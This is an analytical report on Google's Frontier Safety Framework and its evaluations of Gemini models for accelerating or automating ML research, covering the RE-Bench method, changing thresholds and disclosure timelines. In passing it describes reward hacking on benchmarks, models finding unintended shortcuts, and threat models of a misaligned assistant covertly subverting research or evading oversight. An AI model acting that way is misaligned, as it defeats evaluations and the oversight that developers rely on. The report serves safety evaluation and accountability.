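# What Google Has Reported About Gemini Models' Ability to Accelerate AI Research

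## The capability levels and alert thresholds Google set for AI research

Gemini is a family of general-purpose AI models that Google develops through its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Before releasing a new top Gemini model, Google tests it for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. One of these is the ability to speed up or take over machine learning research and development ("ML research"), the work of building and improving AI models. Google publishes its conclusions when it releases the model or later.

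The tests follow Google's Frontier Safety Framework. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented it as a way to prepare for risks beyond those of the models then in use. Google DeepMind lists four versions: 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) and 3.1 (17 April 2026). Google wrote the policy and judges whether its own models have crossed the policy's thresholds. A staff member of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, reviewed the latest version in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and listed this limited external accountability among its weaknesses.

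Google defines critical capability levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google applies mitigations, such as tighter security or monitoring. To set a level, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then determines the minimum set of abilities a model would need to make such harm possible. Besides ML research, the framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.

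For much of the period, the first place to look for a result was the model card, a short public document that Google issues with a model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), a card gives essential information, including known limitations, mitigations and safety performance, and Google may revise it. Google publishes fuller technical reports less often. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promised one report per model family, with the 2.5 report to come once the series was generally available. People could therefore be using a preview model before the detailed account of its tests existed.

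### Why faster AI research counts as a severe risk

The harm Google has in mind comes later, through other people or other models, since a model does no damage merely by writing good training code. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes four threat models, meaning accounts of how the harm could come about.

- Proliferation and misuse. If AI can do the expert work of AI development, a malicious group needs less expertise to build a dangerous system of its own.
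- Dependence on untrusted systems. The more research a company hands to a capable AI assistant, the more openings a misaligned assistant (one with aims its developers did not intend) has to subvert that research without anyone noticing.
- Geopolitical and economic destabilisation. One country or company might automate ML research well before the rest and end up with a dangerous concentration of power.
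- Progress that outpaces institutions. AI could improve faster than human oversight and governance can respond, which would make its development harder to steer.

Google notes that most of these involve well-resourced actors. In this respect ML research differs from the weapons domain, where Google's critical level covers help to actors with low to medium resources.

Google did not make numerical estimates for its ML research threat models, which it judged too abstract, uncertain and novel, with no historical data to draw on. For cyber attacks, by contrast, it had studied more than ten of the most damaging incidents of the past 15 years and asked specialists what each phase had cost the attackers. It set the critical levels for ML research where its research, taken as a whole, suggested "a meaningful need for heightened mitigations". The levels therefore rest on expert judgement, with no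 calculation that an outsider could redo.

The same report explains that Google set two levels because it traced the threats to two capabilities, acceleration and automation. Google expects them to appear together, but either alone could raise some of the risks. For example, an assistant might make every researcher much faster without replacing any of them. Or a model might replace a whole team at the same cost without speeding up progress, if the team had already been waiting for computing time.

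Google has also changed how it classifies this risk. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the framework put ML research under misuse, where the risk comes from someone stealing or abusing the model. Version 3.0 gave it a separate section. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that models at these levels also bring misalignment risks, because they may act without direction and because companies are likely to build them into AI development. Version 3.1 merged ML research and misalignment into one domain, and by October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the critical levels in a chapter called "Loss of Control".

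### From test to decision

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which is version 3.1, has the most detailed account of the procedure. For a critical level it runs like this:

1. Google runs early warning evaluations, which are tests of how close a model is to a critical level. It tries to give the model suitable tools, supporting software and computing time, so that the result reflects what people could build with the model as well as the bare model. For ML research the main test has been RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks.
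2. Google compares the evidence with an alert threshold, a line set somewhat below the critical level. Crossing it means that a model may reach the critical level before Google next carries out a full assessment.
3. If the model crosses that line, Google looks more closely at how near the critical level it is and what risk it poses, with internal and external experts "as needed".
4. Google decides whether the model has reached the critical level. The Gemini 3 Pro report adds a rule for doubtful cases: if the evidence cannot rule out that a model is there, Google labels it accordingly and applies mitigations.
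5. The closer look also feeds a response plan, which usually centres on security and deployment safeguards.

A model can therefore cross an alert threshold without reaching the critical level. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had done this for cyber attacks. Under this framework, a model below every critical level is acceptable to develop and deploy because it should lack the abilities the severe scenarios require.

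The response plan has become milder over time. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before suitable mitigations were ready, it would put further deployment or development on hold, or else add protocols such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said that the plan "may involve" such a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 drop the sentence. They still forbid certain deployments until a review has approved them, but they state that further development does not depend on the deployment safeguards for ML research.

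### The safety buffer

Google does not test continuously, so a result has to remain valid until the next test. The safety buffer, which is the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level, is meant to allow for this. An alert means that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. Saying that a model is "below the alert threshold" is therefore partly a forecast that no model Google builds before the next assessment will reach the critical level.

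If capability is measured on a single scale, the forecast holds when *a* + *g* is less than *c*, where *a* is the alert threshold, *c* is the critical level, and *g* is the largest gain that models could make between two assessments. The forecast can fail if the test mismeasures the current model's capability or if *g* is larger than Google assumed.

The second assumption may not hold for ML research, because the ability under test is the ability to make *g* larger. A model slightly below the acceleration level might already be helping to improve its successors faster than usual, and a buffer based on past progress would then be too small. Google has said in its framework since version 2.0 that it may test more often or move the alert threshold if the rate of progress makes the buffer inadequate. For either change to work, Google would have to notice the faster progress before a model reaches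 the acceleration level.

In version 1.0, Google aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 2.0 said only that it would evaluate them "regularly". Version 3.0 tied the assessment to the first external release of a new frontier model and called for another when a later version of the model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Version 3.1 calls for the repeat only if Google also believes that the gain could materially undermine its earlier case for calling the risk acceptable. Google uses lighter checks on intermediate versions of the model to help decide whether to repeat the assessment.

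The buffer no longer has a stated length. With the sixfold step, readers could at least try to compare a model's gain from six times the effective compute with the distance from *a* to *c*. Google has since withdrawn the step, and neither version 3.0 nor version 3.1 gives a figure for the alert threshold in ML research. The full assessment also depends on external release, while much of the danger in this domain comes from models used inside the company. The lighter checks may catch such a model early, but the framework sets no timetable for them.

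Version 3.1 also allows Google to change the threshold after a model has crossed it. If Google finds that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the response plan may consist of "updating the alert threshold". This is reasonable when the test was too easy, and necessary when models reach the maximum score early. But if Google reports a model below the alert threshold twice, a year apart, the threshold may have changed in between.

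### How the definitions changed

Versions 1.0 to 3.0 each worded the two ML research levels differently. Version 3.1 left them alone.

| Version | Faster research | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Level 1: with wide deployment, could "significantly accelerate AI research" at a leading laboratory, e.g. algorithmic progress at three times the pace, or could do as much for other research groups | Level 2: could automate the whole AI research pipeline for "a fraction of human labor costs" |
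| 2.0 (February 2025) | Uplift level 1: "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | Autonomy level 1: can "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost", compared with humans who use AI tools |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Acceleration level 1: "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Automation level 1: can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" |
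| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 |

The "3X" in version 1.0 and the "2x" in version 2.0 measure different things, so the change does not necessarily lower the bar. Version 1.0 referred to algorithmic progress, the gains that come from better methods, while version 2.0 referred to AI progress as a whole, which also depends on how much computing power companies buy. If better algorithms account for half of the yearly gain, tripling their pace doubles the total, and the two bars are equal. If algorithms account for less than half, version 2.0 set the higher bar, and if they account for more, it set the lower one. Both figures were examples ("e.g."), so neither was a strict cut-off.

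Version 3.0 changed more, starting with the deletion of "can or". Under version 2.0, a model reached the level if people could use it to speed up AI progress substantially, whether or not anyone had. Under version 3.0, the speed-up must have happened. This makes the level harder to reach, or at least later to reach, since a model with the full ability no longer qualifies if nobody has put it to work. The new wording is also difficult to apply in testing before release, because a new model has had little time to accelerate anything except inside Google, and no benchmark can show that it has. Poor benchmark results on research tasks can still support the conclusion that a model hasn't reached the level, since such a model is unlikely to have sped up the field.

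Removing "e.g. 2x" makes the level harder to check but does not clearly raise or lower it, because "substantially" could mean 1.5 times as fast or five times as fast. Replacing "2020-2024 rates" with "historical rates" also makes the level harder to check. The old baseline was fixed, so anyone with a measure of AI progress could compare a later year with it. The new one has no end date, and if it is updated to include recent years, it will include part of the speed-up it is meant to help detect. For example, if the rate of progress doubled smoothly over four years, each year would be only about a fifth faster than the year before. It is also unclear from the definition whether "AI progress" means Google's or the whole field's.

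Flynn and colleagues described the version 3.0 definitions as sharpened to identify the critical threats that call for the strictest governance. That description is fair if "sharpened" means reserved for graver cases. It is wrong if it means that the acceleration level can be applied more precisely, because the text lost its only number and its only dates.

The automation level changed mainly in scope. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 required a model to automate the entire AI research pipeline. Version 3.0 requires it to automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, and "any" is ambiguous. If automating one team's work is enough, the level became much easier to reach, since some teams have narrow and repetitive jobs. If the model must be able to automate every such team's work, the new level is close to the old one, except that it leaves out any parts of the pipeline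 those teams don't handle. Google does not say which it means. The new wording does let Google test models against the concrete tasks of real teams, but the level became harder for outsiders to check because they don't know what those teams do all day or what they cost.

Version 2.0 loosened the cost condition from "a fraction" of human labour costs in version 1.0 to a "competitive" cost, which made the level easier to reach. It also made the level harder to reach by comparing the model with people who already had AI tools. Version 3.0 still requires rough parity with people but no longer specifies whether they have such tools, an omission that will matter more as the tools improve.

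### The tracked level added in April 2026

Version 3.1 introduced tracked capability levels, which mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. The GovAI reviewer distinguishes them from alert thresholds, which signal that a critical level may be close, because reaching a tracked level has consequences of its own. The only tracked level for ML research concerns stealth and situational awareness, so none covers partial acceleration, such as a speed-up of a quarter. A model reaches this level when it understands its own deployment and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

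Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) used almost the same wording for its first "instrumental reasoning" level, an exploratory critical level with no rules for accepting or rejecting the risk. Version 3.1 moved that level down a rank in severity but attached duties to it, including periodic assessments of the risk that remains after mitigation. It also dropped a higher exploratory level for models that could undermine control even while someone monitors their written reasoning. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the tracked level arguably the most important to get right, but criticizes its definition as vague and for not indicating which evaluations would determine whether a model has reached it.

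### Google's own progress as evidence

For the ML research levels, a note in version 3.1 allows Google to use information about its own progress at accelerating ML research as evidence, in addition to tests. Misuse tests have to be conservative because an attacker may put far more effort into drawing a dangerous ability out of a model than Google put into testing for it. But Google does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into ML research than it does. If a model isn't making its own researchers much faster, even though they have every incentive to get the most out of it, then it probably isn't making anyone else much faster either.

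Version 3.0, from September 2025, already had this note in nearly identical words. It also said that Google might base the alert threshold on such information "rather than on evaluation scores". Version 3.1, from April 2026, removed that sentence but added a broader one to its general definition, which says that alert thresholds for any critical level may draw on evaluation results, expert assessments and other sources of information. Under both versions, the alert threshold for ML research need not be a test score.

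Google's own experience is better evidence for the acceleration level than any benchmark, because the level concerns AI's effect on the pace of research. But a company sees a change in its pace only after the change has begun, so that experience gives poor early warning unless Google combines it with forward-looking evidence. Another laboratory can at least try to reproduce a RE-Bench score, but the framework does not commit Google to a particular measure of its pace, such as hours saved or experiments completed per month, or to publishing one.

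### Security and review at the critical levels

Version 3.1 recommends security level 3 for a model that reaches acceleration level 1, and security level 4 for one that reaches automation level 1, but says the whole industry would have to adopt level 4. These security levels come from the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Google may use a lower level if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Before any external release, and before high-risk internal uses such as automating ML research, a Google governance body must also find the remaining risk acceptable based on a safety case, a written argument that mitigations have reduced the severe risks enough.

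## RE-Bench, the test behind the findings

From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google based its conclusions about machine learning research mainly on one benchmark, RE-Bench (short for Research Engineering Benchmark). Wijk and colleagues at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published it in 2024. In each of its seven tasks, an agent (a language model that can write code and run commands on its own) receives a machine learning problem with a valid but poor solution, and has a limited time to produce a better one. The agent is scored on how good its final solution is, rather than simply passing or failing.

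The tasks include:

- Optimize LLM Foundry. Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, while keeping the resulting model the same.
- Restricted Architecture MLM. Build a language model without basic operations such as division and exponentiation. The ban rules out the transformer, the design behind most current language models, because several of its main parts need those operations.
- Scaling Law Experiment. Work with scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, its training and its performance. The agent can't see its score on this one.
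- Finetune GPT-2 for QA. Train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to answer questions.
- Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest. Write software around a model so that it can solve contest problems in the programming language Rust.

METR set the difficulty so that a human expert could make significant progress in eight hours, and it had experts attempt the tasks for comparison. The experts did better relative to the models as the time limit increased. According to CodeSOTA's *RE-Bench*, an undated entry in an online registry of benchmarks, the best models of late 2024 stopped improving after about two hours, while the experts kept improving.

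That comparison involved older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, and there is some evidence that agents now plateau later. *ResearchGym* (2026), a newer benchmark built from published AI research, found that an agent's performance levelled off after about nine hours. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so their results don't establish a trend, but it is no longer safe to assume that agents plateau at two hours.

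A model that plateaus after two hours would waste most of a 32-hour attempt, so it is better to run 16 two-hour attempts and keep the best result. METR therefore compared people and models by total time, which each side could divide into several attempts.

### Google's version, step by step

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used the following procedure.

1. It ran five of the seven tasks. It left out Finetune GPT-2 for QA and Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest because both need internet access, which Google does not allow in this test for security reasons.
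2. It connected the model to METR's "Modular" scaffold with minimal changes. A scaffold is the software that carries out the model's commands on a computer and gives it back the output.
3. The model made 24 separate attempts at each task, with a limit of two hours each.
4. From those 24 attempts, Google drew random samples of 16. Sixteen attempts of two hours make up the 32-hour budget.
5. It took the highest score in each sample. The spread of those highest scores across many samples gave a 95% confidence interval.
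6. For the Scaling Law Experiment, it took the mean of the scores instead of the highest. An agent that can't see its scores can't pick out its best attempt.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had also tried dividing the budget into 43 attempts of 45 minutes each. It has not described giving Gemini a single attempt of eight hours or more. Short attempts suited the models of 2024, but they would understate the ability of a model that is still making progress in its sixth hour.

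Drawing samples in this way, called bootstrapping, normally allows the same attempt to be drawn more than once. If so, a sample of 16 has a 49% chance of including the best of the 24 attempts and an 88% chance of including at least one of the best three. Two or three good attempts therefore largely decide the score. For example, if 21 attempts at a task score 0.3 and the other three score 1.2, the average attempt scores 0.41, but the sample maximums average 1.09.

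This is a fair way to measure what someone could get out of the model if they can run many attempts and easily tell which one worked best, but it is a poor guide to how the model will do in any single attempt.

### How the scores work

One task might measure seconds and another a model's prediction error, so METR puts the results on a common scale. Let *s* be the score of the starting solution, *r* the score of a reference solution written by the task's author, and *y* the score of the agent's solution. Then

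human-normalised score = (*y* − *s*) / (*r* − *s*).

The starting solution scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. An agent scores 0.5 if it closes half the gap between them, and more than 1 if it does better than the reference.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that on one task, Optimize LLM Foundry, the model in Deep Think mode cut a script's runtime from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 seconds for the human reference solution. Google describes this result as "double the human-normalised baseline score", which should mean a score of 2.

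Whether it does depends on what *y* stands for in this task, which the card leaves out. METR most likely uses the logarithm of the runtime, a scale on which every halving counts as the same amount of progress. On that rule the score is

log(300/47) / log(300/94) = 1.60.

Two other rules are possible, and neither gives 2.

| What the task measures | Score for 47 seconds | Runtime needed for a score of 2 |
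|---|---|---|
| Runtime in seconds | 1.23 | Impossible, even at 0 seconds |
| Logarithm of runtime | 1.60 | About 29 seconds |
| Speed (runs per second) | 2.46 | About 56 seconds |

The script ran twice as fast as the human reference solution, taking 47 seconds instead of 94, and the card probably misreports this as a doubling of the score. The statement could still be right if Google normalised against a starting time other than 300 seconds (188 under the logarithmic rule), but nothing in the card suggests this. Any error has little effect on the overall finding, because the difference between 1.6 and 2 on one task changes an average over five tasks by 0.08.

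The example also shows that scores can exceed 1. On the logarithmic rule, each further halving of the runtime would add about 0.6 to the task score and 0.12 to the five-task average. Google compares that average with its alert threshold, so a model could move towards the threshold by becoming extremely good at speeding up code without improving at anything else. Conversely, a model that is superb at one kind of research work and mediocre at four others will have an unremarkable average.

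### What a score of 1 means

A score of 1 on a task means that the agent's solution was as good as the one the task's author wrote. An agent can average 1 without matching the author's solution on every task, because a high score on one task can make up for a low score on another. In Google's version, the score on four of the five tasks also comes from the best of 16 attempts, so only one attempt has to match the author's solution.

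A score of 1, which matches the reference solution, also isn't the score of a typical human expert. The person who wrote a task knows it unusually well and doesn't have to finish in eight hours, whereas the experts had not seen the problem before. One expert working for eight hours may well score below 1. But a 32-hour budget allows four eight-hour attempts, and the best of four experts will usually do better than a single one. A model can therefore beat the reference solution and still score below the experts, or the reverse. A claim that a model matches people given equal time needs a comparison with the experts' results, so Google's charts show a separate human result from METR's study alongside the Gemini scores.

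Models and human experts given equal time can also differ in cost. A model's sixteen attempts can run in parallel and finish in two hours, while four experts each need a working day and a salary. Google's automation level includes a condition on cost, but the normalised score doesn't measure it.

By the time Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had set the alert threshold above human performance because the tasks are short and need little background knowledge of a project, so AI systems should reach human parity on them especially early. That adjustment is sensible, but it means a model below the alert threshold may or may not be below the human experts. Google has reported models with averages above 1 that were still under the threshold.

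### What the benchmark leaves out

Much of ML research is deciding what to work on. Researchers have to guess which ideas deserve a week of computing time, notice when a surprising result comes from a bug, and decide when to give up on a project. In RE-Bench, someone has already chosen the problem, written a working solution and decided how to measure improvement, which leaves engineering and some experimentation. AI companies pay people to do this work, but it's a small part of ML research, as Google acknowledges.

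Feedback is also much faster than in most research. On four of Google's five tasks, the agent can check its score, change something and check again many times within two hours. An idea for training a large model may take weeks to test, and the result may be ambiguous. The Scaling Law Experiment is closer to this, and it is the only task where Google has to drop the best-of-16 rule. When a lab can't tell which of 16 attempts was best, the average attempt is the relevant measure.

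Another problem is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In Optimize LLM Foundry, for example, an agent might write a script that skips the training and copies a finished model instead. The script would run very fast but be useless. Taking the highest score makes this problem worse, because a solution that cheats often scores highest. By the arithmetic above, a single undetected cheat among 24 attempts would determine the result in about half of all samples.

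Evaluators can guard against this by reading the transcripts of the best attempts. Google DeepMind did so for Gemini 3 Pro's cyber tests, where the model had found unintended shortcuts on two of the 11 hard challenges it solved. Experts concluded that the model could probably have solved both properly, and counted both as solved. Google describes no such check for RE-Bench in the same document. Undetected cheating would make a model look more capable than it is, so it does not undermine a finding that the model is below a threshold. But it would matter a great deal if Google used a high score to show that a model had crossed one.

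The benchmark has been public since 2024, so newer models' training data may include discussions of the tasks, or even solutions, which would also raise their scores.

All of these problems make RE-Bench easier than research, or make scores too high. But the two-hour limit and METR's scaffold could make scores too low. Google's researchers can use Gemini with whatever tools they've built for it since 2024, and a colleague can help when it gets stuck. A model may be considerably more useful in that setting than alone in a general-purpose scaffold.

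### From a low score to "no acceleration"

Google uses RE-Bench as evidence for both of its ML research levels, although the benchmark bears on them in different ways. For automation the link is fairly direct: the model works alone on research tasks, and the question is how well it does. For acceleration, Google DeepMind calls the benchmark a "suitable leading indicator" and gives an argument, which goes roughly like this:

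1. RE-Bench covers a narrow subset of what AI researchers do.
2. A model that can't do well even on this subset is unlikely to speed up AI progress in a meaningful way.
3. The model's score is low.
4. So the model is unlikely to be speeding up AI progress in a meaningful way.

The form of the argument is good. If passing an easy test is necessary for doing a hard job, failing it is strong evidence against being able to do the job, however unrealistic the test is otherwise. The weak points are the second and third steps.

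A model can speed up people's work without being able to replace them, which the second step overlooks by treating acceleration as a milder form of automation. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing and debugging code, and an assistant halves that time. Their work now takes 80% as long, so they work 1.25 times as fast, even if the assistant would have failed every RE-Bench task on its own. An assistant can similarly save time by finding relevant papers or explaining an unfamiliar codebase. A low RE-Bench score is therefore good evidence against a doubling of research speed, but rather weak evidence against a 25% gain.

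The third step is persuasive for a model that scores 0.2, because such a model can barely improve on a poor starting solution. But Google counts any score below its alert threshold as low, even when a model's best attempts match or beat the human reference on average. Such a model has passed the easy test by any ordinary standard, so the conclusion has to rest on something else, such as the gap between RE-Bench and real research or Google's own experience of using the model.

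A high score on RE-Bench would also not establish acceleration, because the benchmark differs from real research. Suppose that tasks like these take up 30% of a research team's time and a model does all of them instantly. The remaining 70% takes as long as before, so the team works at most 1.43 times as fast. For the team to work twice as fast, such tasks would have to take up half of its time. A model could therefore far outperform human experts on RE-Bench and still only moderately speed up AI progress.

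The test is most informative when a model scores very low, because such a score nearly rules out full automation and makes a large speed-up unlikely. A score of around 1 or higher mostly shows that Google needs other evidence.

### Saturation and newer tests

By 2026 the best models were at or near that point. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a dataset of pass-or-fail results from METR's public run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97% of the time across the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was second at 62%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 35%, and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7%.

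The lab does not state the pass mark, and the ranking is noisy because there are only seven tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex, at 25%, ranks below the older GPT-5, at 38%. The 35-point jump between two successive Claude models may also be partly noise. Still, the pass-or-fail version of the test can't do much to separate a model that passes almost every time from its successors.

Google's own method gives Gemini 3 Pro an average slightly above the human reference solution. This is compatible with the other figure for the model, because the pass mark, scaffold and choice of tasks may all differ. But much of the gap could come from the best-of-16 rule, since a model that succeeds in about a third of its attempts will almost always succeed at least once in 16.

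Google's continuous scores have more room to rise, since a script can always run a little faster. Even at saturation, scores would keep rising, but the gains would come from cutting more seconds from the same few programs, and each gain would be weaker evidence about research in general.

Other tests cover more of the research process than RE-Bench does. *SEAR*, an October 2026 paper on robotics agents, lists several of them alongside RE-Bench. In PaperBench, from 2025, agents reproduce whole AI research papers from scratch. PostTrainBench, from 2026, tests whether agents can automate post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw language model into a usable one. This task is closer to the work of a team at an AI company, and so to Google's definition of automation.

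*ResearchGym* classes RE-Bench as machine learning engineering and puts itself in a separate category, "closed-loop research". ResearchGym has five tasks with 39 sub-tasks, and is designed to limit the chance that models have already seen the answers. In a single run, an agent beat the human reference solution on one task, which came from a paper that a leading machine learning conference had highlighted in 2025. *ResearchGym* concludes that agents can occasionally reach the state of the art but do so unreliably, and a score based only on the best of many runs would hide that unreliability.

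RE-Bench's cost and hardware requirements hardly matter to Google, but they limit how many outsiders can check its results. *ResearchGym* reports that RE-Bench costs about $123 to run and needs about 640 GB of GPU memory, compared with about $2 and at least 48 GB for MLRC-Bench, which uses problems from machine learning competitions. *ResearchGym*'s own benchmark needs only one GPU.

None of these tests has clearly replaced RE-Bench, and none measures how fast research is moving. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a separate "Holistic Assessment of ML R&D Risks," which covers the pace of AI research and how much of the work still involves people.

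## Gemini 2.0 and the late Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosures, December 2024 to May 2025

Google launched the first Gemini 2.0 model in December 2024. When it revised its framework in February 2025, it said it had applied the framework to Gemini 2.0. Its findings about ML research are much less clear.

Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) came out on 15 April 2025, four months after the model's launch. It lists Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the pre-release tests, but gives no results from them for ML research or any other domain. Its safety figures concern everyday use. For example, policy violations in answers about images rose 1.5 percentage points compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences".

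Gemini 2.0 Pro was the most capable model of its generation and the one most likely to be useful in AI research, but it has the least documentation. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists a card for Flash and one for the smaller Flash-Lite (10 April 2025). It lists none for 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only".

In the May 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind applied its safety buffer, writing that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical capability level. The card compares 2.5 Pro with 2.0 Pro on cyber attacks, but its text on ML research gives no figure for Gemini 2.0, so outsiders could not check that earlier score.

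### Five weeks without results for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, again as an "experimental" model and without a model card. It said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". In *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, the AI blogger TheZvi noted the missing card at the time and called this "a rather widespread release" for something experimental. TIME reported that within days Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

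Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave the company's explanation to TechCrunch on 3 April. She said that an experimental release is a limited one, meant to collect feedback before the production launch, and that Google would publish a card at that launch. She added that Google had already run safety tests. A day earlier, a spokesperson had told Fortune that a card was "forthcoming". According to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), the spokesperson's statement listed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" as the tests done before release. It did not mention framework evaluations, the kind that covers ML research.

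Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card on 16 April 2025, 22 days after releasing the model. Google DeepMind listed Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among its tests but gave no results from them. It promised more reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon".

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". He suggested that either Google had not finished its safety testing or it now held results back until a model had been released to all its users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) quotes two more critics, both from AI policy groups. Peter Wildeford said the model card made it impossible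 to verify Google's safety commitments, and Thomas Woodside pointed out that Google had last reported dangerous capability tests in June 2024, for a model it announced that February.

On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that did contain results, and it updated the card again on 9 May. The April and May versions differ in several ways relevant to ML research.

| | 16 April card | 9 May card |
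|---|---|---|
| Framework evaluations | One item in a list of test types | A long section with results |
| ML research | No result | Average RE-Bench score of 0.73; neither critical level reached |
| Timing of the tests | "prior to release" | No timing given |
| Reports on dangerous capabilities | Promised regularly, "including one coming soon" | No such promise |
| External testers | None mentioned | Mentioned for weapons risks, without names |

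Google removed the whole "coming soon" sentence, including the promise of regular reports, and kept only a commitment to one technical report per model family. The new section could itself be the promised report, which would explain dropping "coming soon" but not the promise of regular reports.

The removal of the words "prior to release" is harder to interpret. In April Google wrote that it had held its evaluations, including those under the framework, before releasing the model. In May it wrote only that it had "conducted" them. The change may be ordinary editing, but neither card dates the RE-Bench runs, so readers of the May version could not tell whether Google had completed them by 25 March. Bankston's second explanation was wrong, since Google published results while the model was still a preview, but his first remained possible for at least some of the tests.

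### The first ML research results

The main ML research result in the May card is Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score of 0.73 on the five RE-Bench tasks, compared with 1 for the human-written reference. Google used this score to answer two questions, both under the February 2025 definitions.

Google answered "No" for Autonomy level 1, which is full automation of AI research at a competitive cost. Its reason was that the model was "still far from matching human performance" on a benchmark that covers only some of the necessary skills.

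Google answered "Likely no" on whether the model had reached Uplift level 1, a substantial acceleration of AI progress. It had no dedicated test for this level yet and used what it called an "inability argument", that the model's median performance on RE-Bench was probably too poor, relative to experts, for it to speed up much of the research process. The card's summary table omits the "likely" and marks both levels as not reached.

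The median is a poor measure for the second question because researchers can keep the best of many attempts, and Google reported that the model's best attempts beat the reference solution. In one of these attempts, on the task that bans division and exponentiation, the model borrowed from MLP-Mixer, a 2021 design that was presumably covered in its training. Google called this "a non-trivial insight" and said that knowledge had taken the place of creativity. That may count against full automation, but knowing which old paper solves a current problem is useful to a research team whether or not it is creative.

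The 0.73 figure comes from a correction on 9 May, when Google said it had recalculated the chart and the table entry for ML research "using METR's methodology". The earlier results had been public for 11 days. The correction note does not cover another sentence in the card, which puts the model's average at "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance". The two figures can't describe the same thing, because if 0.73 were 10–30% of the experts' score, the experts would have averaged between 2.4 and 7.3, far above the reference solutions. Probably either the lower range describes a typical attempt and 0.73 is the best of many, or the sentence is left over from the earlier calculation.

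The human results came from METR, and Google warned that its own scores were "not precisely comparable" with METR's because it had run the tasks on different infrastructure. Google also checked for cheating by looking at the best, median and lowest-scoring RE-Bench runs and using AI to search for obvious cases. It found none, and confirmed that the best run had used a plausible approach.

None of this testing covered the newest model, an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google had released on 6 May. Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, described it as having "even stronger coding capabilities". Google repeated some of its cyber tests on the update because the March model had crossed a cyber alert threshold. For ML research it entered "N/A", arguing that the March model had not reached the alert threshold, which is set below the critical level, so its successor was unlikely to reach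 the critical level. That was reasonable for a revision made six weeks later, and a retest would probably not have changed the conclusion. The new model rose from 70.4% to 75.6% on one coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench, but slipped from 63.8% to 63.2% on another, SWE-bench Verified.

The larger difficulty for outside readers in May 2025 was that Google had published the current score without the alert threshold or an earlier score to show how fast scores were rising. If Gemini 2.0 Pro had scored 0.6, for example, another gain of the same size would take the next model to 0.86. If it had scored 0.2, the next model would reach 1.26, well past the reference solution. Outside readers needed the Gemini 2.0 result to tell these cases apart, and the threshold to know whether either would trigger an alert.

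Google also did not report in the card how much Gemini was already helping its own researchers, which the "has been used" half of the uplift definition covers.

### The commitments and the parliamentarians' letter

The accusation that Google had broken its word rested mainly on two sets of voluntary commitments, the first of which it signed at the White House in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available. SSTI, a US innovation policy organisation, summarises the relevant commitment: companies "will publish reports for all new significant model public releases". Nolan and Kahn quote the requirement that these reports cover the safety evaluations conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities, as far as it is responsible to disclose them.

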